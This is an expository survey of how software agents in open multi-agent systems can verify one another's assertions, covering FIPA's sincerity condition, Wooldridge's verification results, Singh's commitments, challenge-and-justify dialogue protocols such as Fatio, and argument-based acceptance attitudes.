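# Challenging an agent's assertion and demanding its reasons: how far this verifies what the agent says

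## What can be verified about another agent's assertion

A software agent is a program that acts with some independence for a user or an organisation, for example by buying goods, planning deliveries or watching a network. For most such jobs, it has to exchange messages with agents that other people built. Researchers call a group of agents a multi-agent system, and call it open when its members come from different makers and serve different interests. Many of the messages are assertions, which put a statement forward as true. In an open system, the receiver of an assertion cannot look into the sender's program or memory, and the sender may gain by misleading it. Research on argument between agents suggests letting the receiver challenge an assertion as a partial remedy. The sender must then state its reasons, which the receiver can compare with what it already knows.

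Suppose another firm's agent tells a haulier's routing agent that the north road is under water. Each agent has a knowledge base, a private store of beliefs that may contain contradictions because the beliefs come from many sources. The sender's knowledge base may include the statements that the river is above four metres and that the north road is under water whenever the river is above four metres. Together with the conclusion, these statements form an argument, which is a conclusion plus a minimal consistent set of statements from which it follows. That set is the argument's support, and each statement in it is a premise. The set is consistent if the premises do not contradict one another, and minimal if the conclusion no longer follows when any premise is removed. An unneeded fact, such as today being Tuesday, therefore cannot be a premise here.

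### The sincerity condition

Agents from different makers need a common agent communication language: a set of message types, each with a fixed meaning, that wrap around a content such as "the north road is under water". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a standard library of message types. In it FIPA (2002) gives the basic assertion, called "inform", the following precondition:

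Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Here i is the sender, j the receiver and φ the statement. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ is short for Bⱼφ ∨ Bⱼ¬φ, which means that the receiver believes either the statement or its negation. Uⱼφ means that the receiver is unsure of φ but thinks it more likely than not, and Uifⱼφ means that it leans in this way towards either φ or ¬φ. In words, the sender believes the statement and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender need not find out what the receiver thinks, but it must not inform a receiver that it believes has already made up its mind or leans one way. For those cases the library has separate messages that confirm or contradict.

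The first half requires the sender to be sincere, meaning that it believes what it asserts. A sincere assertion can still be false, since the sender may be mistaken. This kind of semantics, which defines a message by the beliefs and intentions its sender must have, is called mentalistic.

Under the standard, a receiver that gets an "inform" may conclude that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes it depends, in FIPA's words, on its "trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". The standard therefore forbids insincerity but gives the receiver no way to detect it. In an annex, FIPA concedes that it has not solved the problem of demonstrating that a given agent is correct with respect to the formal model, and leaves this to further work.

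### Wooldridge's verification problem

Michael Wooldridge had already turned this gap into a formal question in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), which asks how to determine whether a given program respects the defined semantics of a communication language whenever it sends a message. Checking the format of the messages is trivial. Checking the sincerity condition through program verification would mean treating "the sender believes φ" as a specification and proving that the program meets it each time it sends "inform φ". This was difficult because nobody knew how to say when an arbitrary program believes something.

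FIPA's text allows a builder to encode an agent's goals and intentions as explicit terms in a data structure, or to leave them implicit in the call stack and programming assumptions of a simple Java program. In the second case, no one can read the goals and intentions directly from the program. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, give the example of an old piece of software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange messages with agents. No one can prove whether its messages are honest, because no definition specifies what the old software believes. They find the same problem in KQML, an earlier communication language, where a sender may "tell" something only if it believes it and knows that the receiver wants to learn of this belief.

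Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) defines an abstract framework that contains the agents' programs, their local states, the communication language, a second language for stating what each message requires, and functions that interpret these. Verification then means deciding from the program text whether a message's requirement holds when the agent sends it. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper, Wooldridge showed that this question is undecidable for the FIPA semantics, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The summary also describes his two example frameworks, one using classical propositional logic and the other a logic of knowledge tied to program states, in which the question is decidable but co-NP-complete. For a problem in that class, a short counterexample is enough to show that an agent violates the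 rules, but no known method confirms compliance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Wooldridge's 1999 repair replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that any program can have. A program's local state is its current position in its code and the contents of its memory. The program knows φ if φ holds in every state of the whole system in which the program has its present local state. Suppose a program reaches its "send" line only after another program has opened a valve, and nothing in the system ever closes the valve again. The valve is open whenever the first program is at that line, so the program knows this, even if no variable in its memory records it. Under Wooldridge's proposal, an "inform" message is legitimate only if the sender knows its content in this sense.

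This condition is precise, but it has become stronger. Whatever a program knows is true in every state that looks like the present one, including the present state itself. A program therefore cannot know something false, and a sender that follows the rule asserts only truths. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept and said he did not intend it to be adopted.

Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, which automatically tests whether a finite-state system satisfies a logical specification, to agents whose language lets the developer define what each message requires. Vieira and colleagues tied the meaning of messages to AgentSpeak, a programming language for which earlier work had defined exactly what it means for an agent to believe something. They acknowledge that their results formally hold only for AgentSpeak agents.

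All of these methods require the observer to have the program, or at least to know which language its author wrote it in. A certification body might meet that requirement, but the haulier's routing agent does not, because all it has from the sender is a message about a road.

### Singh's public commitments

Munindar Singh, who worked on agents for electronic commerce, drew the more radical conclusion that it is a mistake to define messages by private states at all. His paper *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* argues that communication is a public act, and that current theories do not let anyone determine an agent's beliefs uniquely, even with full knowledge of its internal workings. Singh compares communication to an auction, where a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended. A social semantics therefore defines a message by the public commitments it creates.

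Singh took the content of these commitments from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that every communication carries three claims that a listener may dispute. Write C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y that p". When x informs y of p, Singh has x take on:

- C(x, y, p), a commitment that p is true;
- C(x, y, xBp), a commitment that x believes p;
- a commitment to the whole group in which the two agents operate that, if x informs y of p, then p holds. Singh reads this as the claim that x has reason to know p.

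Any participant can keep a record of such commitments and judge from the messages alone whether others honour them. But Singh says the three are not equally easy to check. One can verify or falsify a commitment to a fact by challenging the fact. For the third, and others that rest on the group's rules, one can appeal to an authority the group recognises. A commitment to a belief is much harder to check, because one would have to infer the sender's beliefs from what else it says and does, which works reliably only under strong assumptions about its design. He concludes that in open environments agents "cannot safely determine whether or not another agent is sincere".

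Sincerity therefore remains part of what an assertion means, as an obligation of the sender to the receiver, but the receiver cannot check it. This treatment of sincerity seems right, although it leaves the receiver with little prospect of proving that the sender was insincere. Singh also does not describe a procedure by which a challenge would settle a disputed fact.

### Four things to verify

The dispute becomes easier to follow once one separates four properties that an assertion might have, each of which needs different evidence.

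- Truth: the statement matches the world. The routing agent could establish this by sending someone to look at the road, but if looking were cheap it would hardly need the message.
- Sincerity: the sender believes the statement. A lie is an assertion that the sender itself believes to be false. To confirm sincerity directly one would have to read the sender's knowledge base.
- Consistency: the statement does not contradict what the sender said before. A record of past messages is enough to check this.
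- Reasons: the sender can produce an argument for the statement. The receiver needs a rule that obliges the sender to answer, and some way to judge the answer.

None of the four guarantees another. A sender with a faulty river gauge may sincerely make a false assertion and give reasons for it. A liar with bad information may tell the truth by accident. An agent that keeps repeating the same lie is consistent, and it may also have prepared supporting premises that it does not believe but can recite when asked.

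Some failures are informative. If the sender asserts at nine that the north road was dry all night and at ten that it was under water at midnight, at least one of the statements is false. The receiver cannot tell from this which one is false or conclude that the sender lied, because the sender may have received a better report in the meantime.

FIPA's precondition concerns sincerity. Wooldridge instead requires knowledge, which implies truth. Singh's three commitments cover truth, sincerity and something close to reasons, and the public record he proposes lets others check an agent's consistency.

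### The argument for challenging

The proposal to verify assertions by demanding reasons comes from *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination* (Parsons and McBurney, 2002). People who hear something surprising ask how the speaker knows it, and speakers who expect the question often answer it in advance, as in "It is raining; I got soaked through." Parsons and McBurney want agents to rely on reasons in the same way, both in their own reasoning and with each other. An agent uses arguments to resolve contradictions in its own knowledge base, so it always has a rationale for what it believes. It may assert only what it has an argument for, and it accepts from others only claims supported by an argument.

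They derive a first reason for trusting assertions from this, which they call naive. If agents can assert only what they have better grounds to believe than to disbelieve, a receiver has some guarantee that what it hears is true. Their paper then raises the objection that agents may lie, and that "a suitably sophisticated agent will always be able to simulate truth-telling".

The naive step of replacing "believes" with "has an argument for" has two weaknesses. First, even among honest agents, it guarantees only that the sender has weighed its own information, which may be poor. Second, the rule "assert only what you have an argument for" refers to the sender's private knowledge base, just as FIPA's precondition refers to the sender's private beliefs, so a receiver cannot observe compliance with either. The step changes what an honest agent does before it speaks, but it does not solve Wooldridge's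 problem.

The second step makes the sender's argument public. The receiver can always challenge an assertion, and the sender must then state its reasons. The receiver checks these against what it knows and, Parsons and McBurney write, accepts only things "that it has no reason to doubt". This ability to question gives the language "a degree of verifiability" that others, such as the original FIPA semantics, lack. The receiver never sees the sender's knowledge base. It examines the argument in the sender's message, and can dispute a premise or argue for the opposite conclusion.

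The claim is modest. It takes up a few sentences in a paper that describes itself as more of a survey than a report of new results, and no theorem or experiment supports it. It is also comparative: a receiver that can ask for reasons is better placed than one that can only decide whether to trust. The paper doesn't promise a check on sincerity, and its introduction says that one can never fully verify the truth of what an agent says about its private beliefs. One can assess the consistency of what the agent says and ask for its reasons, so the paper claims a direct check on two of the four properties.

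It is less clear what the receiver's acceptance of a statement shows about its truth, partly because Parsons and McBurney state the receiver's standard in two ways. In one passage, the receiver accepts a statement if the reasons for it are more compelling than the reasons against it. In the other, it accepts only what it has no reason to doubt. A receiver with a strong argument for a statement and one weak reason to doubt it would accept the statement under the first standard but not under the second.

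Under either rule, the result also depends on what the receiver knows. Suppose the sender answers a challenge with its two premises about the river. A receiver whose own gauge reads two metres has grounds to reject the first premise. A receiver with no gauge, map or earlier reports finds nothing wrong with either premise, so it will accept the claim of a flood even if the claim is false.

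## Setting rules that oblige the sender to give reasons

Asking "why?" helps a receiver only if the sender has to answer. Researchers create that duty with a protocol, a set of rules for which messages an agent may send at each point in a dialogue and what each message commits the agent to. Philosophers wrote such rules for human debaters before anyone applied them to software.

### From Hamblin and Mackenzie to software agents

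*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) traces the modern study of formal argument dialogues to two works that the philosopher Charles Hamblin published in 1970 and 1971. Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store, a public record of what the speaker has asserted or accepted. A speaker who has to stay consistent may add a statement only if it does not contradict the record. Hamblin called the store "a kind of persona of beliefs", in a passage quoted in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009), and added that it need not match what the speaker believes. Agents that cannot inspect one another's beliefs can therefore still hold a speaker to the record.

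The philosopher Jim Mackenzie built on this with a game called DC, published in 1979. He was studying question-begging, the fallacy of assuming what one is supposed to prove. In the game, two players argue over a statement. Each may assert or withdraw statements, ask whether something is true, challenge what the other has asserted, and demand that the other resolve a contradiction.

*Modelling dialogues using argumentation* (Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, 2000) adapts DC for software agents. It gives each player a private knowledge base beside its commitment store, so that a program can use its own arguments to work out which moves it may make. It leaves out withdrawal, makes acceptance an explicit message, and lets an agent put forward the whole support of an argument at once, where DC allowed one statement at a time. An agent may answer a challenge only with the support of an argument for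 the challenged statement, so "why?" obliges it to give reasons.

They acknowledged that nothing in their rules stopped an agent from challenging the same statement forever. They assumed that agents would keep to the subject and stop when finished, and expected an institution the agents belonged to to enforce this.

### The moves and the commitment stores

In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002) kept the moves and closed the gap by writing a separate protocol for each type of dialogue. In the table, p is a statement and S is the support of an argument.

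| Move | Precondition | Effect on the commitment stores |
|---|---|---|
| assert(p) | The agent's assertion rule allows p | p enters the agent's own store |
| assert(S) | The agent's assertion rule allows it | Every premise in S enters the agent's own store |
| accept(p) | The agent's acceptance attitude allows p | p enters the store of the agent that accepts it |
| accept(S) | The acceptance attitude allows every premise in S | Every premise in S enters the store of the agent that accepts it |
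| question(p) | None | None |
| challenge(p) | None | None |

The assertion rule has a weaker and a stronger version. Under the weaker one, a confident agent may assert any statement for which it can construct an argument. Under the stronger one, a thoughtful agent may assert a statement only if it has an acceptable argument for it, meaning one that survives every attack the agent can construct from what it knows. The receiver's counterpart to this rule is its acceptance attitude, which ranges from credulous to skeptical.

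Each agent can read both stores. Once the sender has asserted that the river is above four metres, the receiver can combine this premise with its own beliefs to see what follows or whether they conflict.

Parsons and colleagues define an agent's commitment store as a subset of its knowledge base, so an agent in their model cannot fabricate support by putting forward premises it does not hold. Their results describe agents that obey the rules. A challenge does not change either agent's commitment store, so if the dialogue broke off straight after "why?", the record would show the assertion but not that the sender still owed a reason for it.

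### The information-seeking protocol

In an information-seeking dialogue, one agent wants an answer that it believes another agent has. The protocol for a statement p runs as follows.

1. The receiver sends question(p).
2. The sender replies with assert(p), assert(¬p) or assert(U), where U means that it cannot give an answer.
3. The receiver accepts the reply if its acceptance attitude allows, and otherwise challenges it. It cannot challenge U, which ends the dialogue at once.
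4. The sender answers a challenge with assert(S), where S is the support of an argument for the challenged statement.
5. The receiver goes back to step 3 for each premise in S in turn.

No agent may repeat a message, and an agent that has no legal message left ends the dialogue.

Suppose the haulier's routing agent asks whether the north road is under water, and the sender asserts that it is. The routing agent cannot accept this on the sender's word, so it challenges the assertion. The sender then states its two premises, that the road floods once the river is above four metres and that the river is above four metres now. The routing agent accepts the first premise because it knows from its map that this is true. Its own gauge reads two metres, so it challenges the second.

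The sender can always answer a challenge. It needed an argument before it could assert that the road was under water, so it can state that argument's support. It can also give an argument for each premise, though that argument may be trivial. A stored belief q follows from the set {q}, so ({q}, q) counts as an argument. When the routing agent asks why the river is above four metres, the sender may therefore just repeat that it is.

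This satisfies the protocol without giving the receiver anything new. The sender may also have deeper grounds, such as a gauge reading from which the river level follows, but step 4 requires only the support of *an* argument, and the sender chooses which. Worse, if the sender has "the north road is under water" among its stored beliefs, the definitions let it answer the first challenge by repeating that belief as its own support. The protocol therefore allows question-begging, although it descends from DC, which came out of a study of question-begging. A builder who wants the duty to give reasons to yield new information would have to add a rule, for instance that a statement may support itself only if the sender has no other argument for it. The receiver could not check from outside whether the sender obeyed that rule either.

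The ban on repetition makes the dialogue end. In the example, the question, the assertion, the first challenge and the support make four messages. Each premise the routing agent rejects adds a challenge and an answer. If the answer is the premise itself, the routing agent is no closer to accepting it and may not ask again, so with two premises the exchange takes at most eight messages. The sender might prolong it with deeper arguments, but a finite knowledge base yields only finitely many. Parsons and colleagues prove that the dialogue ends for every combination of their assertion rules and acceptance attitudes.

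Parsons and colleagues stipulate without explanation that the receiver cannot challenge U, but the rest of the system depends on this rule. A challenge demands the support of an argument, and U is a special character for which no argument exists. If a sender had to defend U, it would be unable to reply, so the system could not guarantee that every challenge has an answer. However, because only an agent that chooses to assert something has to give reasons, a sender that knows the road is dry and wants to keep this from the haulier can reply U and need not say anything more.

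Parsons and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the protocol, which is that the sender can never persuade the receiver to change its mind. They write that a cautious or skeptical receiver either accepts the answer immediately or never accepts it. Their proof, however, allows a skeptical receiver to accept the answer after seeing the support. If it still objects then, nothing the sender can say will help. Suppose the sender knows that a lorry hit the routing agent's gauge last week. The sender has no occasion to mention this, because the routing agent never has to reveal that the gauge is its reason for doubt, and the sender may only state arguments for its own claim.

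Parsons and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that the protocol is only for seeking information, and they provide a separate protocol for persuasion. In the persuasion protocol, an agent that cannot accept p must assert ¬p if its assertion rule allows, and may challenge p only if the rule does not. The routing agent would have to assert that the road is not under water and defend this claim, and the agents would then discuss its gauge.

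### Fatio and the cost of a challenge

McBurney and Parsons (2004), in *Locutions for Argumentation in Agent Interaction Protocols*, took a different route to the same duty. FIPA's standard library had no messages for asking for or giving reasons, so they proposed a protocol named Fatio whose five moves a builder can add to the library's 22:

- assert: the speaker puts forward a statement and takes on a dialectical obligation, which is a duty to justify the statement if another participant asks;
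- question: another participant asks for the justification and takes on no obligation;
- challenge: another participant asks for the justification and takes on an obligation of its own, to justify why it does not assert the statement itself;
- justify: the speaker gives an argument, and must then justify that argument too if someone asks;
- retract: the speaker withdraws a statement or an argument, which cancels the obligation to justify it.

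Each agent has a public store that records what it has to justify. When the sender asserts that the north road is under water (f), the entry (sender, f, +) goes into the sender's store. If the routing agent, which is the receiver, challenges f, the entry (receiver, f, −) goes into the routing agent's store. A plus sign means the agent has to argue for the statement, and a minus sign means it has to argue against it.

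A receiver can thus choose how much to reveal. If the routing agent questions the flood report, it can keep quiet about its gauge. If it challenges the report, the sender may ask why, learn about the gauge, and reply that the gauge is broken. An agent has to be ready to give reasons only when it openly disputes a claim, so it can ask for information without explaining itself. This seems better than the information-seeking protocol when both agents have something to learn. It suits a receiver less well when the receiver suspects a lie and does not want to tell the sender what it knows.

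FIPA's "inform" requires the sender to believe what it says. According to Pasetto and Benzmüller's *Implementing the Fatio Protocol for Multi-Agent Argumentation in LogiKEy*, a Fatio assertion instead requires the speaker to *want* the others to believe that it believes the statement. This condition still concerns a private state, but it doesn't exclude lying, because a liar also wants to be believed sincere.

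The duty to reply proved awkward to formalise. One of Fatio's rules requires a speaker to answer a question or challenge immediately with a justification. Read literally, this does not let the speaker withdraw the claim instead. When Pasetto and Benzmüller translated Fatio into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2024, they found that the defined effects of a question included the speaker having already given a justification, which cannot yet be true when the question takes effect. They removed this effect and suggested handling the duty through the rules on the order of moves or through a model of how the agents decide. They tried the result on only a few small dialogues. McBurney, in *Some Protocols of Peter McBurney*, lists two papers from 2010 in which other researchers applied Fatio to conflicts between the routing policies of separately run parts of the internet.

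### Choices the designer has to make

The information-seeking protocol has no move for withdrawing a claim, so whatever the sender asserts stays on its record. Most other designs allow withdrawal and therefore need a way to stop a sender from withdrawing a claim while keeping everything that implies it. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, van Veenen and Prakken require that once an agent has withdrawn a statement, its remaining commitments do not entail that statement. A sender committed to both premises about the river could withdraw the flood claim only by also giving up a premise.

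The paper's worked example shows how an argument over reasons can change which offers are allowed. Paul rejects Olga's offer of a Peugeot, saying that French cars are unsafe, and cites a car magazine as evidence. Olga replies that the magazine is German and biased against French cars. Paul counters that the magazine is well regarded, but he cannot support this when Olga asks, so he withdraws his objection to French cars and then his rejection of the offer. If he had defended his reason successfully, the rules would have barred Olga from making any offer that conflicted with it. Instead, she may now offer him another French car.

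Banning repetition guarantees that a dialogue ends, but strict rules can also stop two agents from finding an answer that follows from what they jointly know. Parsons and colleagues show this for inquiry, where neither agent knows the answer and the two try to work it out together. One agent knows that q implies p and that r implies p, and the other knows r, so together they can prove p. But if the first agent opens with "q implies p", the dialogue never reaches r, because the protocol does not let the agents go back and try another line.

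Prakken thinks how strict the rules should be depends on the setting. Where time and resources are short, it may be best to let each agent make only one move per turn, in reply to the move just made. A routing agent whose lorry reaches the junction in ten minutes, for example, needs these strict rules. With more time, agents can explore alternatives and return to earlier choices.

A designer can also limit challenges according to what they would achieve. In van Veenen and Prakken's protocol, every move is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has conceded it or if every attack on it is out, so a move that nobody has answered is in. An agent may reply only if the reply could change the status of the opening claim. This keeps the agents on the subject without capping the number of challenges. In the information-seeking protocol, the receiver may challenge only what it cannot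 accept. This prevents idle questions, but it also means the receiver cannot test the sender by challenging an answer that the receiver already accepts.

The burden of proof determines who wins when neither side has the better argument. In the persuasion protocol of Parsons and colleagues, it lies with the persuader. If a confident, cautious persuader has an argument for p and a cautious opponent has an equally strong argument for ¬p, the persuader loses and the opponent keeps its view. This is the sensible default for a receiver worried about deception, although a truthful sender will sometimes fail to convince.

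A sender may also fail to answer a challenge. Under the persuasion protocol, an agent that cannot make the required move concedes. Under van Veenen and Prakken's rules, an unanswered "why?" is "in", so the claim it attacks is "out", and the agent that made the claim is losing until it answers. Both rules make a challenge count even if the agent ignores it. But they refer to turns, and messages on a real network can be late or lost, so a builder has to add a deadline and decide whether a sender that misses it has refused to answer or lost its connection.

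### Private conditions in a public protocol

An outside observer cannot verify compliance with the assertion rule because, like the FIPA rules it was supposed to improve on, it depends on the sender's private state. Van Veenen and Prakken raise this objection against a negotiation protocol that Amgoud, Parsons and Maudet published in 2000. The information-seeking protocol of 2002, which they do not discuss, has the same feature. McBurney and Parsons conceded the general point in 2009, classing the 2000 rules as private because some of the conditions describe states that other participants cannot observe.

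van Veenen and Prakken's own protocol does without private conditions. A move is legal if it fits the public course of the dialogue: it answers an earlier move of the other side, it is relevant, and it keeps the speaker's recorded commitments consistent. Anyone with the transcript can check this. In exchange they give up the guarantee that the dialogue ends, because the rules no longer assume a fixed knowledge base from which an agent must eventually run out of arguments, and an opponent can keep challenging premises. They count this as an advantage, since real agents consult databases, ask third parties and make new observations in the middle of a discussion.

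The objection holds against the precondition but is weaker against the challenge. An observer cannot tell whether the sender had an argument when it asserted that the road was under water. Once the routing agent challenges the assertion, however, the observer can see whether the sender produces premises, whether they contradict one another, and whether the conclusion follows from them, all without access to the sender's knowledge base. The theorem that the sender can always answer depends on the private precondition. Without that precondition, some senders will have no answer when challenged, and the protocol needs a public consequence for them, such as forced withdrawal or loss of the argument.

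Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, had proposed in 2002 to define each message on two levels. Their paper predates van Veenen and Prakken's, so it is no reply to it, but it addresses the same difficulty. The reasoning level states what should hold inside the agent. The commitment level states what changes in the public record, where each agent's store has four parts:

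CS = ⟨S, IR, IQ, IC⟩

S holds the statements the agent has asserted or promised. The other three hold other agents' requests (IR), questions (IQ) and challenges (IC) that the agent still has to deal with.

In the flood example, the reasoning level requires the sender to have an argument for f before it asserts f, and the commitment level adds f to S. When the routing agent challenges f, the reasoning level requires nothing, and f goes into the sender's IC, provided that f is in its S. Everyone can now see that the sender owes an argument. The sender settles the debt with a move named "argue", which removes f from IC if the premises really support it and adds the premises to S, where they are open to challenge in turn. It may instead withdraw f. (As written, the rule for withdrawal deletes f from S but leaves the challenge in IC, which looks like an oversight.)

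Obliging the sender to give reasons fixes a weakness in the 2002 dialogue protocols, where an unanswered challenge left no record. It also gives "commitment" a definite meaning. In Amgoud and colleagues' system, an agent committed to the truth of a statement must justify it when challenged. They complain that a social semantics leaves it unclear whether the agent must be able to justify the statement, defend it against attack, or believe it.

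The proposal only half answers the objection. Its reasoning level still contains conditions that no observer can check, and treating that level as separate does not change this. But the commitment level works without those conditions. An institution could impose a usable duty to give reasons by enforcing only the commitment level, which is public, and could treat the reasoning level as advice to whoever programs the agents.

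### What current agent protocols require

Builders who connect agents today mostly start from newer standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent based on a language model to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) governs exchanges between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation took over the A2A project in August 2026 and also hosts MCP. Its guide for builders dates version 1.0 of A2A to March 2026 and lists four things that this version standardises, none of which is a challenge or a justification: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and the artifact that a task produces.

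Under the principle of "Opaque Execution", the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides that agents collaborate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, without needing to share their internal thoughts or plans. This does not rule out challenges, because the sender chooses what to state in support of an argument and reveals nothing else about its workings. An A2A message can carry structured data, so two builders could agree to send challenges and supports inside it, and their agreement would oblige the sender to answer.

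*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most handle transport, data formats and the life cycle of a task increasingly well, but offer only limited mechanisms for clarification, context alignment and verification. A duty to justify claims would be one form of verification, so this finding makes a general duty of this kind look unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) observes that many modern approaches prefer to define messages by public commitments and explicit protocols. Hamblin's commitment stores and Fatio's obligations could be built on such definitions, if someone wrote the rules.

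They would also have to solve the more basic problem of making sure that both agents mean the same thing by the same words. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes A2A and MCP as standardising the envelope of a message but not managing its meaning. In its example, the receiving agent can parse a flight-booking request perfectly, but nothing ensures that both agents mean the same thing by "New York". The logical protocols avoid this problem by assuming a shared formal language. If the haulier's agent and the sender mean different roads by "north road", the sender can answer every challenge correctly and the routing agent will still send the lorry the wrong way.

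The closest recent proposal to a duty of justification concerns actions more than assertions. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to be able to demand and give accounts of their conduct when something has gone badly. They take three phases from research on public administration: an agent gives an account, the other party debates it with the agent, and that party then passes judgment and may impose a sanction or a remedy. They call for a debate protocol with "why" questions and "what if" questions, which would explore how the outcome would have changed if the agent had known or done something else. They name dialogue games as a basis for the protocol but do not supply it, and they describe their paper as a research agenda.

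Their fictional example is an earthquake relief operation in which a robot delivers supplies hours late. A human operator asks why it did not take the direct route and learns that a rescue robot was in the way. The delivery robot's detour then met an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it had not requested a new aerial survey and learns that its rules allowed this only when the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour.

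Two parts of this proposal would strengthen a protocol for assertions. First, an agent that expects to give an account has to keep a record of what it knew and which options it considered, rather than rely on whatever it happens to have stored when questioned. Cranefield and Oren leave open how complete this record must be. Second, the party that hears a poor account can impose a sanction, whereas under the dialogue rules a sender that fails to justify its claim only loses the argument.

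## Checking the stated reasons against what the receiver knows

Once the sender has answered a challenge, the receiver has to judge the answer. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) gives an exact test for this, in which the receiver combines the sender's premises with its own beliefs and checks whether the sender's argument survives every attack the receiver can build from them.

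Suppose a factory's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent about a spare part. The supplier's agent is honest, and asserts d, "the part arrives by Friday". The purchasing agent challenges this, and the supplier's agent states two premises:

- w: "the part is in the warehouse";
- w→d: "if the part is in the warehouse, it arrives by Friday".

### Arguments and undercuts

Parsons and colleagues write an argument as a pair (H, h), where H is the support and h the conclusion, so the sender's argument is ({w, w→d}, d). As before, H must be consistent and minimal, and h must follow from it (H ⊢ h). The premises in H come from Σ, the set of all statements the receiver can use. Σ combines the receiver's own knowledge base with the sender's commitment store.

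Σ as a whole may be inconsistent, and always is when the two agents contradict each other. The receiver can then build arguments that conflict. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion denies one of the other's premises. Suppose the purchasing agent believes a, "yesterday's count found none", and a→¬w, "if yesterday's count found none, the part is not in the warehouse". From these it can build ({a, a→¬w}, ¬w), which undercuts the sender's argument by denying w.

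An undercut must attack a premise, so an argument for ¬d does not by itself undercut an argument for d. The receiver can usually turn the argument for ¬d into an undercut, because ¬d and w→d together imply ¬w, which contradicts the premise w.

When something the receiver believes undercuts the sender's premise, the premise usually undercuts that belief too. Once the sender has stated w, the receiver can combine it with a→¬w and conclude ¬a, that it is false that yesterday's count found none. Logic shows that a, w and a→¬w can't all be true, but it doesn't show which to give up.

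### Strength and the acceptable set

To settle such conflicts, Parsons and colleagues sort Σ into numbered layers. Layer 1 holds the statements the agent believes most firmly, layer 2 the next most firmly, and so on. The level of a support is the highest layer number among its premises:

level(H) = the largest i for which H contains a statement from layer i

Higher-numbered layers hold weaker beliefs, and an argument has the level of its weakest premise. If the sender's two premises are both in layer 2, its argument has level 2, and moving w→d to layer 1 would not change that.

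When an argument B undercuts an argument A, A defends itself against B only if A is strictly stronger, meaning level(A) < level(B).

Other arguments may still defend an argument that can't defend itself. A set of arguments S defends A if, for every B that undercuts A and that A cannot defend itself against, S contains some C that undercuts B and that B cannot defend itself against. Suppose the sender's premises and the receiver's two statements about the count are all in layer 2. The argument from the count undercuts the sender's argument, and since the two are equally strong, the sender's argument cannot defend itself. But suppose the receiver also knows, in layer 1, that the warehouse was closed yesterday and that there was no count if it was closed. The receiver can then build a level-1 argument for ¬a. This argument undercuts the argument from the count and is stronger, so it defends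 the sender's argument.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The receiver starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly. F(∅) contains the arguments that need no help, either because nothing undercuts them or because they defend themselves against everything that does. F(F(∅)) adds the arguments that those defend, and so on:

acceptable set = F(∅) ∪ F(F(∅)) ∪ F(F(F(∅))) ∪ …

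If the knowledge base is finite, a round eventually adds nothing. The receiver has then reached a fixed point of F, a set that F maps to itself. In the example, the first round adds the argument about the closed warehouse, and the second adds the sender's argument.

This construction yields the least fixed point, which is the smallest set with this property, but there may be larger ones. For example, two equally strong arguments may undercut each other while no other argument attacks either. The set containing just one of them is a fixed point, because that argument attacks its attacker and so defends itself in the same sense that S defends A. The set containing just the other is also a fixed point, and there is no reason to prefer either set. A receiver that starts from the empty set accepts neither argument.

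### Credulous, cautious and skeptical receivers

Parsons and colleagues define three acceptance attitudes. When the sender has asserted p:

- a credulous receiver accepts p if it can build any argument for p;
- a cautious receiver accepts p if it can build an argument for p and no stronger argument for ¬p;
- a skeptical receiver accepts p if it has an acceptable argument for p.

The receiver may use the sender's stated premises in all of these, so a credulous receiver ends up accepting everything the sender asserts. A sender that obeys the protocol can always answer a challenge with a support, and the receiver can build the same argument from that support. This is enough for a credulous receiver to accept the claim, even if it also has a much stronger argument for the opposite. Its challenge can thus only catch a sender that breaks the rules, for example by offering premises from which the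 claim does not follow.

Parsons and colleagues also consider a "querulous" agent, which requires an acceptable argument for the claim, for each premise of that argument, for each premise of the arguments for those premises, and so on without end. They prove that it accepts exactly the same statements as a skeptical agent with the same information. This is because any argument that attacks the premise w on its own must conclude ¬w, so it also undercuts the full argument for d. If the full argument survives that attack, w does too, because w alone is at least as strong as the whole support and any argument that defends the support also defends w.

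The qualification "with the same information" matters because the proof compares two ways of testing one fixed set of statements. In a dialogue, asking why w is true may bring out a new statement, such as "Monday's stock record lists it", which the receiver may be able to attack because it knows that the record is out of date. Further challenges can therefore give the receiver more statements to test, although they don't improve the test itself.

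Suppose the sender's premises lie in layer 2. The table gives the verdict on d under each attitude, depending on what the receiver knows about the count.

| What the receiver holds | Credulous | Cautious | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a→¬w in layer 1 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| a and a→¬w in layer 2 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| a and a→¬w in layer 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
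| nothing about w | accepts | accepts | accepts |

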